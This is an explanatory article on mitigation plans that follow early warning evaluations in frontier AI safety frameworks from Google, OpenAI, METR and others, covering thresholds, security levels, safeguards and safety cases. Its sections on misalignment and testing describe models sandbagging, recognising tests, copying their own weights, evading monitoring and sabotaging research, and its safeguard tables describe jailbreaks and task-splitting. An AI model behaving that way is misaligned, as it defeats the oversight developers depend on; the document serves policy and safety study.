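# Mitigation plans after a passed early warning evaluation: what an AI developer must commit to before deployment

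## What does it mean for a model to pass an early warning evaluation?

An early warning evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model is getting close to being able to help someone cause severe harm, for example by guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. Google, OpenAI and other companies that build the most capable models run these tests during development and before release. A model passes by doing well at the dangerous task, so a pass is a warning that this model, or one soon to follow it, may need safeguards that the developer has not yet put in place.

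When a model passes an early warning evaluation, the developer must decide how to respond and record the decisions in a mitigation plan: which safeguards to build, what further tests to run, and on what conditions to release the model to users. The idea in this form dates from May 2024, when Google DeepMind issued version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described the framework's three components in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*: identifying capabilities that could do severe harm, testing models for them periodically, and "applying a mitigation plan when a model passes our early warning evaluations". They added that the plan should take into account the balance of benefits and risks and the contexts in which Google intends to deploy the model.

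*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, counts Google as the third frontier developer to adopt a safety framework. Google has revised the framework three times. The latest version is 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April 2026; Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found no newer one in late September. Google calls the mitigation plan a "response plan". Some of the revisions changed what happens after a model passes an early warning evaluation, and which model this applies to.

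### From threat model to threshold

Before developers can write such a test, they have to decide which abilities would be dangerous. They do this through threat modelling, which means working out, usually with specialists in the field, how an attack or accident could unfold and what part a model could play in it. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's survey of practice at the industry association's member companies, gives the example of laboratory skill. If experts believe that a lack of hands-on skill stops most novices from building a biological weapon, then a model that supplies that skill removes a bottleneck to real harm.

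Google turns each threat model into a Critical Capability Level (CCL). It traces the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm and defines the CCL as the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to play a role in that harm. One of the original CCLs, "Bio amateur enablement level 1", covers models that significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats, in a way that increases that person's ability to cause severe harm "compared to other means". A model that only repeats what a search engine would find therefore does not reach this CCL. Google reasoned that many such threats are beyond amateurs because they do not know how to acquire and misuse them, and that a language model could supply that knowledge through plausible attack strategies or detailed instructions. A CCL describes the model without its safeguards, so a product built on a model that reaches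 a CCL may still carry little risk if the safeguards work.

Google sets a threshold somewhat below each critical capability level (CCL), because a test triggered only at the CCL would come too late. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run it, exist from the moment training ends, and a thief who copies them can remove any safeguards the developer trained in. Security therefore has to be ready before the model reaches the CCL. The gap between the threshold and the CCL is the safety buffer. In version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the threshold was the "pass" condition of the early warning evaluations, and in version 2.0 (2025) it became the "alert threshold".

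Measuring how close a model is to a capability it lacks is difficult. Testers can split a hard task into component skills, grade the difficulty in steps, or give partial credit for incomplete attempts. The Frontier Model Forum lists all three as approaches that some developers have begun to explore. Dragan and colleagues pointed to Google research on estimating how close a model is to succeeding at a task it currently fails. In the most realistic tests, novices attempt a simulated version of the dangerous project, some with the model's help and some without, and testers compare how far they get. Such studies are too expensive to run on every model.

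Failing to pass is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than passing is that it has one. A model may score badly because it refused to answer, because it underperformed on purpose (sandbagging), or because the testers did not try hard enough to draw the ability out. Google tries to guard against the last problem by including the capabilities that reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding would add. Fine-tuning is further training for particular uses, and scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. A pass is also imperfect evidence, because the tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Google acknowledged in 2025 that it had chosen its critical capability levels (CCLs) conservatively and that it was "not clear to what extent CCLs might translate to harm".

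Under version 3.1, a pass no longer always comes from a test score, because alert thresholds may draw on expert assessments and other information as well as evaluation results. For the CCLs that concern machine learning research and development (ML R&D), meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research itself, Google may look at how much its own research has accelerated. The reasoning is that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into such research than Google does, so its own experience is a fair guide to what a model can do there. Google's staff can therefore judge whether a model has reached the threshold without relying on a fixed score.

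### The safety buffer in numbers

Version 1.0 specified the size of the buffer. Google aimed to test its models "every 6x in effective compute" and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute combines model size, the amount of training data, computing power and improvements in algorithms into a single measure of how far a model has advanced, using scaling laws (the regular relationships between a model's inputs and its performance). A better algorithm raises effective compute even if spending on hardware stays the same. Google roughly estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large.

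Suppose a model would reach the bio amateur CCL at 36 units of effective compute, and Google tests at 1, 6 and 36 units. If the tests are so hard that only a model of 10 units or more can pass, the 6-unit model fails, training continues, and the model has already reached the CCL by the next test. For the warning to come in time, the 6-unit model has to pass. In general, a model must pass by the time its effective compute equals that of the CCL divided by the ratio between tests, which in this example is 36 / 6 = 6 units. Google set the same condition in a footnote, committing to choose evaluations that it was confident a model would pass before coming within 6x of the CCL, or within three months of fine-tuning.

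This guarantees a warning before the CCL, but the warning may come only just before it. If the tests are instead run at 5, 30 and 180 units, the 5-unit model correctly fails, since the mark is at 6. The 30-unit model passes, but the CCL is then only a factor of 1.2 away. The room left after a pass can be anywhere from the full sixfold to almost nothing, depending on where the tests fall.

How long the buffer lasts in calendar time depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, a sixfold buffer lasts 12 × ln 6 / ln *g* months. Google published no growth rate with the framework, so the following figures are only illustrations:

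| Growth in effective compute per year | Time a full 6x buffer lasts |
|---|---|
| 6x | 12 months |
| 10x | about 9 months |
| 36x | 6 months |

At all of these rates, the three months allowed for fine-tuning are the tighter limit. Fine-tuning has probably also become the more important of the two. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the counterpart to Google's document, noted that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and that OpenAI was therefore releasing better models more often than ever. Three months is enough time for testing, since the Frontier Model Forum estimates that a bottleneck assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results need further investigation. It seems much tighter for building safeguards, especially security measures that involve new hardware.

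Google dropped the fixed schedule within nine months. In version 2.0, from February 2025, it promised only to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly". Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that September, tied testing to releases, and version 3.1 keeps that approach with more detail. Google now does a full assessment, called a critical capability assessment, before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. A later version gets another one if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable. To find out, Google runs lighter checks on successive versions after rounds of post-training. It can also skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body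 accepts the risk.

There is a sensible case for this, because a schedule based on effective compute requires testing models that have barely changed and can miss a jump in capability that comes from something other than compute. But the buffer no longer has a published size. Google's 2026 glossary places alert thresholds "marginally earlier than our CCLs". Whether that is early enough depends on how much a model can gain between two assessments, and Google gives no figure for this. Google does reserve the option to test more often or move the thresholds if progress outruns the buffer. The release rule also sets no date for assessing a model that stays inside the company, although Google runs parts of the process during development and requires a review before high-risk internal uses of models that have reached an ML R&D or misalignment threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*,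 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, found that only nine of twelve developers' policies addressed how often to evaluate.

### What a pass sets off

Under version 3.1, when a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how near the model is to the CCL and analyses the risk, with internal and external experts "as needed". It then draws up a response plan. Most such plans centre on security mitigations, which protect the weights, and deployment mitigations, which limit what users can get the model to do.

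The plan can also involve much less than that. If Google judges that the risks remain acceptable and that the model is still distant from the CCL, the response may consist of updating the alert threshold. Under the earlier versions 2.0 and 3.0, Google might instead adopt additional assessment processes for distant models, to flag when stronger mitigations became necessary. Updating the threshold can be useful, because a test that models routinely pass no longer separates worrying models from ordinary ones, and the developer needs a harder test to get another warning. But the company that received the warning also decides where to set the new threshold, and moving a threshold takes far less work than building safeguards. An outsider could tell honest recalibration from a weakened commitment only by seeing the old threshold, the new one and the reasons for the change. The GovAI review makes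 the broader complaint that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Google has also changed which model the plan is for. In version 1.0, Google committed to "apply appropriate mitigations to models that reach evaluation thresholds", so the safeguards went to the model that had passed. The glossary of version 3.1 describes response plans as preparation "for future models reaching a CCL". The main text of version 3.1 is less clear, but its rule for accepting risk fits the glossary. Google deems a model's risk acceptable for further development and deployment if the model has reached neither a CCL nor one of the lower levels Google added in 2026.

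Suppose a model crosses the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Google then judges it to be just below the CCL. Under the 2024 wording, this model would receive mitigations suited to the danger. Under the 2026 wording, Google may release it with its existing protections while it prepares for the next model under the response plan. The released model would still have some protection, because Google applies some safeguards throughout a model's life and may strengthen them before a CCL is reached if it sees fit. Using the buffer to prepare for the next model is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the closer assessment. If Google wrongly concludes that the current model is below the CCL, the safeguards that model needs will not be ready until its successor.

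### Tracked levels and other developers' thresholds

The lower levels that Google added in 2026 are called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs). *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that Google updated for the new edition, says they are meant to spot and evaluate "potential less extreme risks sooner". TCLs and alert thresholds both sit below a CCL, but an alert threshold marks when a model is close to being able to contribute to severe harm, while a TCL concerns a smaller harm that the model could contribute to already. One of the two TCLs covers models that give actors with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks with "significant but not severe" harm.

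A model that reaches a TCL must itself go through an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, and Google has to accept that risk before releasing the model. This closes part of the gap left by the glossary's wording, but only where a TCL exists, and there is none for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. Google has begun to use the new levels, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate TCL assessments for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for loss of control. The GovAI review points out that Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice.

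The second TCL covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Version 2.0 defined a CCL in almost the same way and prescribed automated monitoring of the model's reasoning as the response. The capability has therefore formally moved down a tier, but the process around it is firmer than in version 3.0, where the misalignment levels were exploratory and Google attached no explicit rule for accepting the risk.

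OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. It counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure people in the thousands, or if the economic losses would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. A High capability significantly increases an existing route to such harm. In biology, this means meaningfully helping a person with basic technical training to create a known threat, which is close to Google's original amateur level. A Critical capability opens an unprecedented new route, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel pathogen. High requires security controls during development and safeguards before deployment, while Critical requires safeguards during development even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. Reaching High can serve as an early warning for Critical. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI treats High as the milestone by which it must have made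 significant progress on the safety and security work that Critical will require. In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time, for cybersecurity, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the framework by then.

Shanghai AI Laboratory uses red lines to mark outcomes it considers intolerable and yellow lines to mark concrete threat scenarios that could lead to them. A yellow line therefore corresponds to an alert threshold. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and is fit for routine deployment with continuous monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger mitigations and controlled deployment, so the response applies to the model that set off the warning, unlike in Google's glossary. In the red zone, development, deployment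 or both must stop until the developer has adequately reduced the risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies this scheme to 18 models from several companies. None crossed a red line, and most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and it wanted more detailed threat modelling before claiming anything further.

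## What should a mitigation plan contain?

After a warning, a developer has to write down what it will do about one particular danger, how it will check that the measures work, and who may approve a release, whichever thresholds it uses. METR has published two templates for companies to adapt. The fuller one, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), is for developers of the most capable models, and *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a simpler version for companies whose models are less advanced. METR warns that the safeguards in the fuller template may be too weak for the dangers it pairs them with, so the template is more useful as a checklist than as a standard.

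### The finding and the threat model

The plan should first state which test the model passed, its score, the tools it had, and how far that result is from the level at which the developer expects severe harm. This distance is easy to state if the threshold is measurable. In METR's cyber example, a model reaches the threshold when it can solve attack exercises that take a median human expert eight hours, half of the time. A model that solves half of the four-hour exercises is still below the threshold, and anyone can track the gap from one model to the next. METR also has the developer give early, middle and late estimates of when it will reach the next tier, so that the people building safeguards know how long they have.

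The plan should next describe the threat model, because the choice of safeguards depends on whom they have to stop. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) considers a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Safeguards can work by delaying such a person, since each lost day makes them more likely to give up. A professional hacking group has more money and patience, and may prefer to steal the model. If a plan names only "cyber misuse", nobody can judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

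### Security mitigations

Most other safeguards depend on keeping the model weights secure. Classifiers, account checks and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply when a thief runs the stolen weights elsewhere. Refusal training is built into the weights, but the thief can remove it with further fine-tuning. The developer cannot ban the thief's account, patch the stolen copy or recall it.

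Removing dangerous knowledge from the model itself would hold up better if the model were stolen, and METR includes filtering hazardous chemical and biological material out of the training data as one such measure. Clymer and colleagues say it is unclear how well this works, because much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses. They add that researchers have got around current methods for making a trained model forget it.

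Developers often describe their security on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. The scale ranks protection by the attackers it should withstand. Google has added its own level, "Security Level 2+".

| Security level (SL) | Attackers it should stop | Where Google recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | |
| SL2+ (Google's addition) | Insiders and well-resourced groups that are not states | Misuse CCLs: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN); cyber; harmful manipulation |
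| SL3 | Most malicious actors, including insiders | Models that have substantially accelerated AI progress |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber organisations | Models that can replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those organisations | |

For SL2+, Google adds measures to SL2 such as background checks, teams that look for insider threats, searches of the training data for tampering, and a round-the-clock hunt for intruders. On paper, this addresses much the same attackers as SL3, but at SL3 Google may also prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone and harden its infrastructure further. In version 1.0, the first step above ordinary industry security already corresponded to roughly SL3, although Google had not yet decided which CCLs would require it.

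Google accepts SL2+ for biological and similar weapons, reasoning that the people who would gain most from the model have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. This assumes that the thief and the eventual user are the same person. A more capable group could steal the weights and publish them, and Google lists leaks among the dangers. Google also accepts SL2+ for cyberattacks. It acknowledges that well-resourced states might want the model, but it expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the harm, and it judges that higher security would hold back innovation too much. METR's template sets SL3 for both dangers, to be in place before the developer builds a model that reaches the threshold. METR's choice seems the safer default, because a developer can do little after a theft.

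A security level is a goal, so the plan also has to say how someone will check that the developer has reached it. Google follows RAND's goals but does not commit to RAND's lists of concrete measures, and it checks its infrastructure with penetration tests, in which friendly attackers try to break in. METR proposes that an outside security organisation audit the developer whenever the developer believes it has moved up a level, and that the developer publish a roadmap with a projected date for each level. The highest levels may be delayed, since the measures for SL4 and above existed only in outline in 2025, according to METR. Google recommends SL4 for models that can replace its research teams.

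### Deployment mitigations

Once the weights are secure, people can misuse the model only through the product. Clymer and colleagues expect leading companies to use the safeguards below, and they and METR describe most of the limits given here.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training: the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests | Plain requests from people with no skill at evasion | Jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering), harmless-looking rewording, and tasks split into innocent parts |
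| Classifiers: separate models check each request and answer, and block the harmful ones | Many jailbreaks that work on the main model alone | Jailbreaks that also fool the classifiers, and tasks split among several companies' models |
| Account checks: the developer suspends and then bans users who keep making suspicious requests | Long campaigns of trial and error | Users who succeed early, or who do the harm before anyone notices |
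| User verification: users prove who they are | Anonymous misuse, and a quick return after a ban | Borrowed identities, and verified users with bad intentions |
| Bug bounties: the developer pays outsiders who report jailbreaks | Weaknesses that outsiders find and report | Weaknesses that their finders keep, or sell for more |

These safeguards depend on each other. A ban barely slows an attacker who can open a new account in a minute, so bans need user verification. A bounty reduces risk only if the developer fixes the reported weakness. In the scheme Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer adds each new jailbreak to the training data and updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours. It also buys jailbreaks on the black market when the price falls to what a novice might pay.

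The right mix of safeguards depends on the danger. For biological and chemical weapons, METR wants robust refusals and filters, and thousands of hours of testing that find no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that unlocks almost any answer. For cyberattacks, it asks only for "best-effort" refusals and filtering, and relies more on verification and monitoring. A developer could, for example, send an unverified user's advanced hacking requests to a weaker model. This approach makes sense because a security engineer checking a company's network asks many of the same questions as an attacker. Strict refusals would block the engineer too, whereas verification gives the developer some evidence about which of the two is asking.

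Every safeguard in the plan needs a test that it could fail. METR wants the developer to find out whether the safeguard works as intended, how far attackers can get around it, and how likely it is to become less effective later. Testing should be most thorough for the safeguards that the release decision depends on most.

Much of this work falls to a red team, people the developer pays to try to defeat its safeguards. Red teams can fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the safeguards. An employee with shares in the company has a reason not to delay the launch, and a contractor on a flat wage may get bored. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that red team members receive bonuses for success, hold no shares in the company, and have at least as much information and money as a real novice attacker would.

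### From fixed levels to a process

In version 1.0, Google used four levels of deployment mitigation to set how good the test results had to be. Level 0 was the safety training and filtering that any model gets. At level 1, Google would use the industry's full range of safeguards against the specific capability, and red teams would check them periodically. At level 2, it would write a safety case, use it to set a robustness target aimed at keeping incidents below a prespecified number, and release the model only after showing that the safeguards met the target. Level 3 required high confidence that nobody could access the capability at all, and Google said that how to achieve this was an open research problem.

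Version 3.1 replaces the levels with a process. Google builds a set of safeguards, tests them, estimates the risk that would remain, and improves the safeguards until it considers that risk acceptable. An internal body reviews the result before external release, and Google may later revise the assessment and safeguards in response to incidents.

Midway through this process, the developer assesses residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place. It starts from what the model could do without safeguards, then uses test results, such as refusal rates and resistance to jailbreaks, to estimate how often an attacker would still succeed. It also has to consider how likely people are to try, how much damage they could do, and whether the model might improve or the safeguards fail after the assessment. METR has the developer work through concrete scenarios, estimate the probability and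 severity of each, and add a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. Whether the resulting risk is acceptable also depends on the scale of the release and on what rival models can already do.

The change to a process has advantages. Google can fit the safeguards to the danger; even in 2024, it described the levels as illustrative and in need of tailoring. Every model that reaches a CCL now needs a safety case, which version 1.0 mentioned only at level 2. The procedure also now includes revision after release.

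The main loss is the numerical target that level 2 would have required Google to set before seeing the red team's results. Under version 3.1, Google needs only to find the remaining risk "acceptable", and it can make that judgement when it already has the results and perhaps a launch date. Red-teaming is now just one example of a possible test. Level 2 also included some protection against misuse by Google's own staff, such as automated monitoring of large internal deployments, but Google now considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient.

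The loss is smaller than it may seem, because version 1.0 never tied a CCL to a mitigation level. Google left that to later mitigation plans, so version 1.0 never required any model to meet a level 2 target. A developer can also get the benefits of both approaches by following the flexible process and writing the pass mark into the plan before testing begins.

### Building a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to release for a particular use. The structure ties each test result to a stated claim, so a reviewer can challenge the claims one at a time. AI developers are still learning to write safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that the complexity emerging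 at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

Clymer and colleagues wrote their example for a hypothetical developer whose assistant would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer wants to show that the safeguarded assistant does not add more than a set amount of expected harm, the threshold *T*. This conclusion rests on three claims:

- The assistant could add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular pathway.
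- The safeguards, and the developer's rules for responding to problems, keep the risk from that pathway below *T*.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the product is available.

Most of the work is in supporting the second claim. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice on this pathway would need to ask. The red team then tries to get useful answers from the safeguarded assistant. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the assistant without safeguards. The grades give a curve for each tester, showing how many requests the tester fulfilled after a given number of hours.

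Testers can start with the easiest requests, which a real attacker often could not do, so the test is conservative. Constant bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer only tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to keep the results realistic. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

The next step converts hours of evasion into risk. The expected harm in a year is

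*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a success. The function *p*(*t*) is the chance that a novice who invests time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying, so the integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates *R* for a world with the safeguarded assistant and for one without any assistant. The difference is the uplift, which must stay below *T*.

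The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. A novice who needs *r* requests and makes *Q* requests a day would take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards. Safeguards increase this to *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the evasion time that the red team measured.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that novices make 20 attempts a year, each success does $100 million of damage, and every novice gives up after 60 days. Over those 60 days, a novice has a 1% chance of success with no assistant and a 5% chance with an unsafeguarded one. Over 30 days, the chance with the unsafeguarded assistant is 2%. Without safeguards, the uplift is 20 × $100 million × (5% − 1%) = $80 million a year. If evading the safeguards takes 30 of the 60 days, the novice has only 30 days left to use the assistant's help, and the uplift falls to 20 × $100 million × (2% − 1%) = $20 million a year. If *T* is $30 million,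 the developer may release the assistant only with its safeguards.

If someone then publishes a universal jailbreak, the evasion time drops to almost nothing and the uplift climbs back towards $80 million. The rise is gradual because novices still need weeks to carry out their plans. In one simulation with example figures, Clymer and colleagues found that risk crossed the threshold three months after such a jailbreak appeared. Their hypothetical developer keeps red-teaming after release and promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month of seeing the risk rise, which is soon enough in that simulation. They stress that one month is arbitrary, and a real developer would have to work out its own figure.

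The inputs are the weakest part of such a case. Nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack in a given year. If the example above had 40 attempts instead of 20, the uplift with safeguards would be $40 million, and the developer would have to hold back the product even though its test results were the same. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they support several claims, including that the set of requests is representative, with expert judgement alone. They also assume that a published jailbreak does not change the number of attempts, although an easy method could well attract more people. A developer can compensate by choosing pessimistic numbers, but if it does so everywhere, the risk model will flag products that are safe enough.

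Clymer and colleagues say the method is difficult to use where there are many routes to harm, where a few requests are enough to cause harm, or where the harm comes quickly. Cyberattacks can have all of these features. A plan for a cyber warning can still use the same structure, but the developer will probably need to react within hours or days.

The developer has to show that the model behaves in tests as it will in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues could argue that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing, but that assumption has become harder to defend. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI now wants its safety cases to cover whether a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. A developer writing a safety case today should have direct evidence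 on whether its model does this.

### Who decides, and what reopens the decision

Someone has to read the safety case and decide. Version 3.1 of Google's framework assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying that body. METR divides the responsibility between several roles. The head of research or product owns the risk, a risk officer who isn't responsible for launching products monitors how the owner handles it, a board committee oversees both, and auditors check that the process works. METR's simpler template also has the company name one person primarily responsible for keeping safeguards in line with capabilities.

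Naming the decision-maker lets others hold that person to account. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that a named team at OpenAI used to judge whether a model had reached a critical threshold, so regulators, reporters and the company's own staff knew whom to ask. After the reorganisation, senior people inside the teams that ship the product made that judgement, and OpenAI had not said who they were.

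OpenAI has drawn up a more demanding procedure for training runs. As 卜 describes it, a member of another team looks for holes in the safety case, independently estimates the risk, and presents both in a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run alone. This makes it easier to stop than to proceed, which is sensible when a mistake could be severe, but everyone with a veto works for the company. For a model that could automate AI research, METR would also require a third-party organisation to approve the safety case.

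The decision should also lapse when its reasons no longer hold. METR says a developer should update its assessment after new abilities gained through further training or tools, new uses, serious incidents or near misses with this model or a similar one, or evidence that the original tests were misleading. For the most capable models, METR also expects an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions. The developer can watch for such developments by searching for traces of its model in known malware, collecting reports from users, and giving outside researchers access. METR's template also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. It allows two days for a first report to the authorities if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, and five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights.

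Google sends important changes to a safety case back to its internal reviewers, but it has not published specific triggers or deadlines. The assumptions in a safety case make good triggers. If the case assumes that nobody can find a universal jailbreak in less than 100 hours, then the discovery of one in ten hours should automatically reopen the deployment decision. Agreeing on this is easier before release, when no customers rely on the model yet.

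### When the danger is the model's own action

The measures described so far protect against people who misuse a model. They do much less if the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Checking users' identities does not help when no user is to blame, and safeguards introduced only at release come too late if the model already writes code and runs experiments inside the company.

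A plan for this danger therefore has to cover internal use. Google requires a review before high-risk internal uses, such as having the model help build security infrastructure. The safeguards it lists include limiting what the model can access, monitoring its actions, auditing, and training it to behave as intended. The residual risk assessment may consider what the model tends to do as well as what it can do.

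METR's template is more specific about what could go wrong. It has a tier for models that could sabotage the developer from within by copying their own weights out of the company, undermining safety research, corrupting the training of later models, evading monitoring, or setting up hidden copies of themselves with access to computing power. Before using such a model internally, the developer should give it only the permissions it needs, monitor its written reasoning automatically, require human approval for high-stakes decisions, and search the company's code and training data for signs of sabotage. The red team takes the model's role and tests whether it could get around these controls if it tried.

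Training needs its own safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that strengthening safeguards at every stage of training had become more urgent because of a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and signs that OpenAI's Astra model might be approaching the Critical threshold. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had grouped the company's measures by stage: sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

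Some of these measures have numbers that other developers could copy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI checks the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces, passes possible problems to automated investigators, and aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. The article also reports that the training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI also wants to keep tamper-proof records of its models' actions so that investigators can reconstruct an incident, and to publish its findings once an investigation ends.

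The evidence that a mitigation plan will work is weaker for misalignment than for misuse. A company can test its safeguards against misuse by hiring people who resemble the attackers it fears, but it has no equally good stand-in for a misaligned model more capable than the ones it has studied. METR acknowledges that models may learn to pursue side goals without revealing them in their written reasoning, that some future models may produce no readable reasoning at all, and that methods for building and criticising safety cases for misalignment remain limited. This is a reason to rely more on restricted permissions, which limit the damage even when monitoring misses something.

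### A sample plan

The plan below is an example. The model, Heron 2, and its scores, dates and targets are invented. The critical level follows METR's eight-hour threshold, and the reaction times are short because a cyberattack can unfold quickly.

| Part | Commitment and target | Owner | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Heron 2 solved 54% of four-hour attack exercises (alert threshold: 50%) and 31% of eight-hour ones (critical level: 50%). The plan covers Heron 2 and its successors. | Head of evaluations | 11 January 2027 |
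| Threat model | Criminals with moderate skills use the model against hospitals and utilities, or a larger group steals the weights. | Head of threat research | 25 January |
| Security | Reach SL3, with confirmation from an outside auditor. Until then, do no training that would raise cyber capability. | Chief security officer | 31 March |
| Deployment | Give full cyber abilities only to verified organisations. Block 99% of known attack prompts while refusing at most 2% of genuine defensive requests. | Head of product safety | 15 April |
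| Red-team test | Twenty outside testers spend 100 hours each. None finds a universal jailbreak or fulfils more than 5% of 200 harmful requests. | Head of red team | 30 April |
| Residual risk and safety case | Show that expected added damage stays below $30 million a year, even with twice the expected number of attacks. A member of another team writes a dissent report. | Chief risk officer | 14 May |
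| Decision | The chief executive decides. The chief risk officer and the chief security officer can each veto the release. | Chief executive | 21 May |
| Monitoring | Review priority alerts within 30 minutes and repair jailbreaks within 24 hours. If a repair fails, suspend the affected cyber abilities within another 24 hours. | Head of operations | From release |
| Reopening | Decide again within seven days of a universal jailbreak, a score of 50% on eight-hour exercises, a breach of weight storage, or a serious incident with a similar model. | Chief risk officer | At least every six months |

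## How are benefits, risks and deployment context weighed?

The Heron 2 plan allows the developer to release the model only if the added damage stays below $30 million a year. Google has not set itself a fixed limit of this kind. In 2024, Dragan and colleagues instead wanted each plan to weigh benefits against risks for the deployment Google had in mind, because safeguards can slow innovation and keep useful capabilities from many people. This balance therefore affects both whether to release the model and how strict its safeguards should be. Dragan and colleagues did not explain how to calculate it.

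### What Google takes into account

Version 3.1 has much more detail on the risk side. When a model has reached a CCL or TCL for misuse, Google may consider five factors in judging the risk that remains:

- how well the safeguards work in tests
- how likely misuse is, how much harm it would do, and how likely someone is to get round the safeguards or disable them
- how large and how public the release is
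- what other publicly available models can do, and how well their safeguards prevent misuse
- how often people have attempted this kind of misuse before, and how severe the results were

Developers can use the record of past incidents to justify weaker safeguards as well as stronger ones. Google reasons that its safeguards do not have to be as strong if the data suggest that few people attempt a certain kind of misuse. This reasoning is weak for a new capability, because no earlier model had it for people to misuse. A low number of incidents is better evidence when similar models have been public for a year or two.

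Benefits are considered through proportionality, the principle that a safeguard should be in keeping with the risk it addresses, and not as one of the five factors. Google calls this principle central to deciding whether a safeguard has reduced the risk enough, and describes the aim as "balancing safety with innovation". Requiring stronger safeguards for larger dangers is uncontroversial. Counting lost innovation against a safeguard goes further, because a very useful model could then be released with weaker protection than an equally dangerous but less useful one. Google counts lost innovation this way for harmful manipulation. It argues that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself, and it treats both points as reasons against security measures that would greatly reduce innovation. It also acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

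### A worked calculation

Most of the five factors fit into one product, a simpler version of the calculation in Clymer and colleagues' safety case:

added expected harm per year = *A* × *b* × *Δp* × *H*

Here *A* is the number of attempts per year to cause harm with the model, and *b* is the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. *Δp* is how much the model's help raises the attacker's chance of success, and *H* is the harm from one success. The table applies the formula to three ways of releasing the same model. All the numbers are invented.

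| Release | *A* | *b* | *Δp* | *H* | Added expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with 300 vetted users | 0.02 | 30% | 5 percentage points | $1 billion | $300,000 |
| Public release through the developer's own service | 20 | 5% | 5 percentage points | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Open-weight release | 20 | 100% | 5 percentage points | $1 billion | $1 billion |

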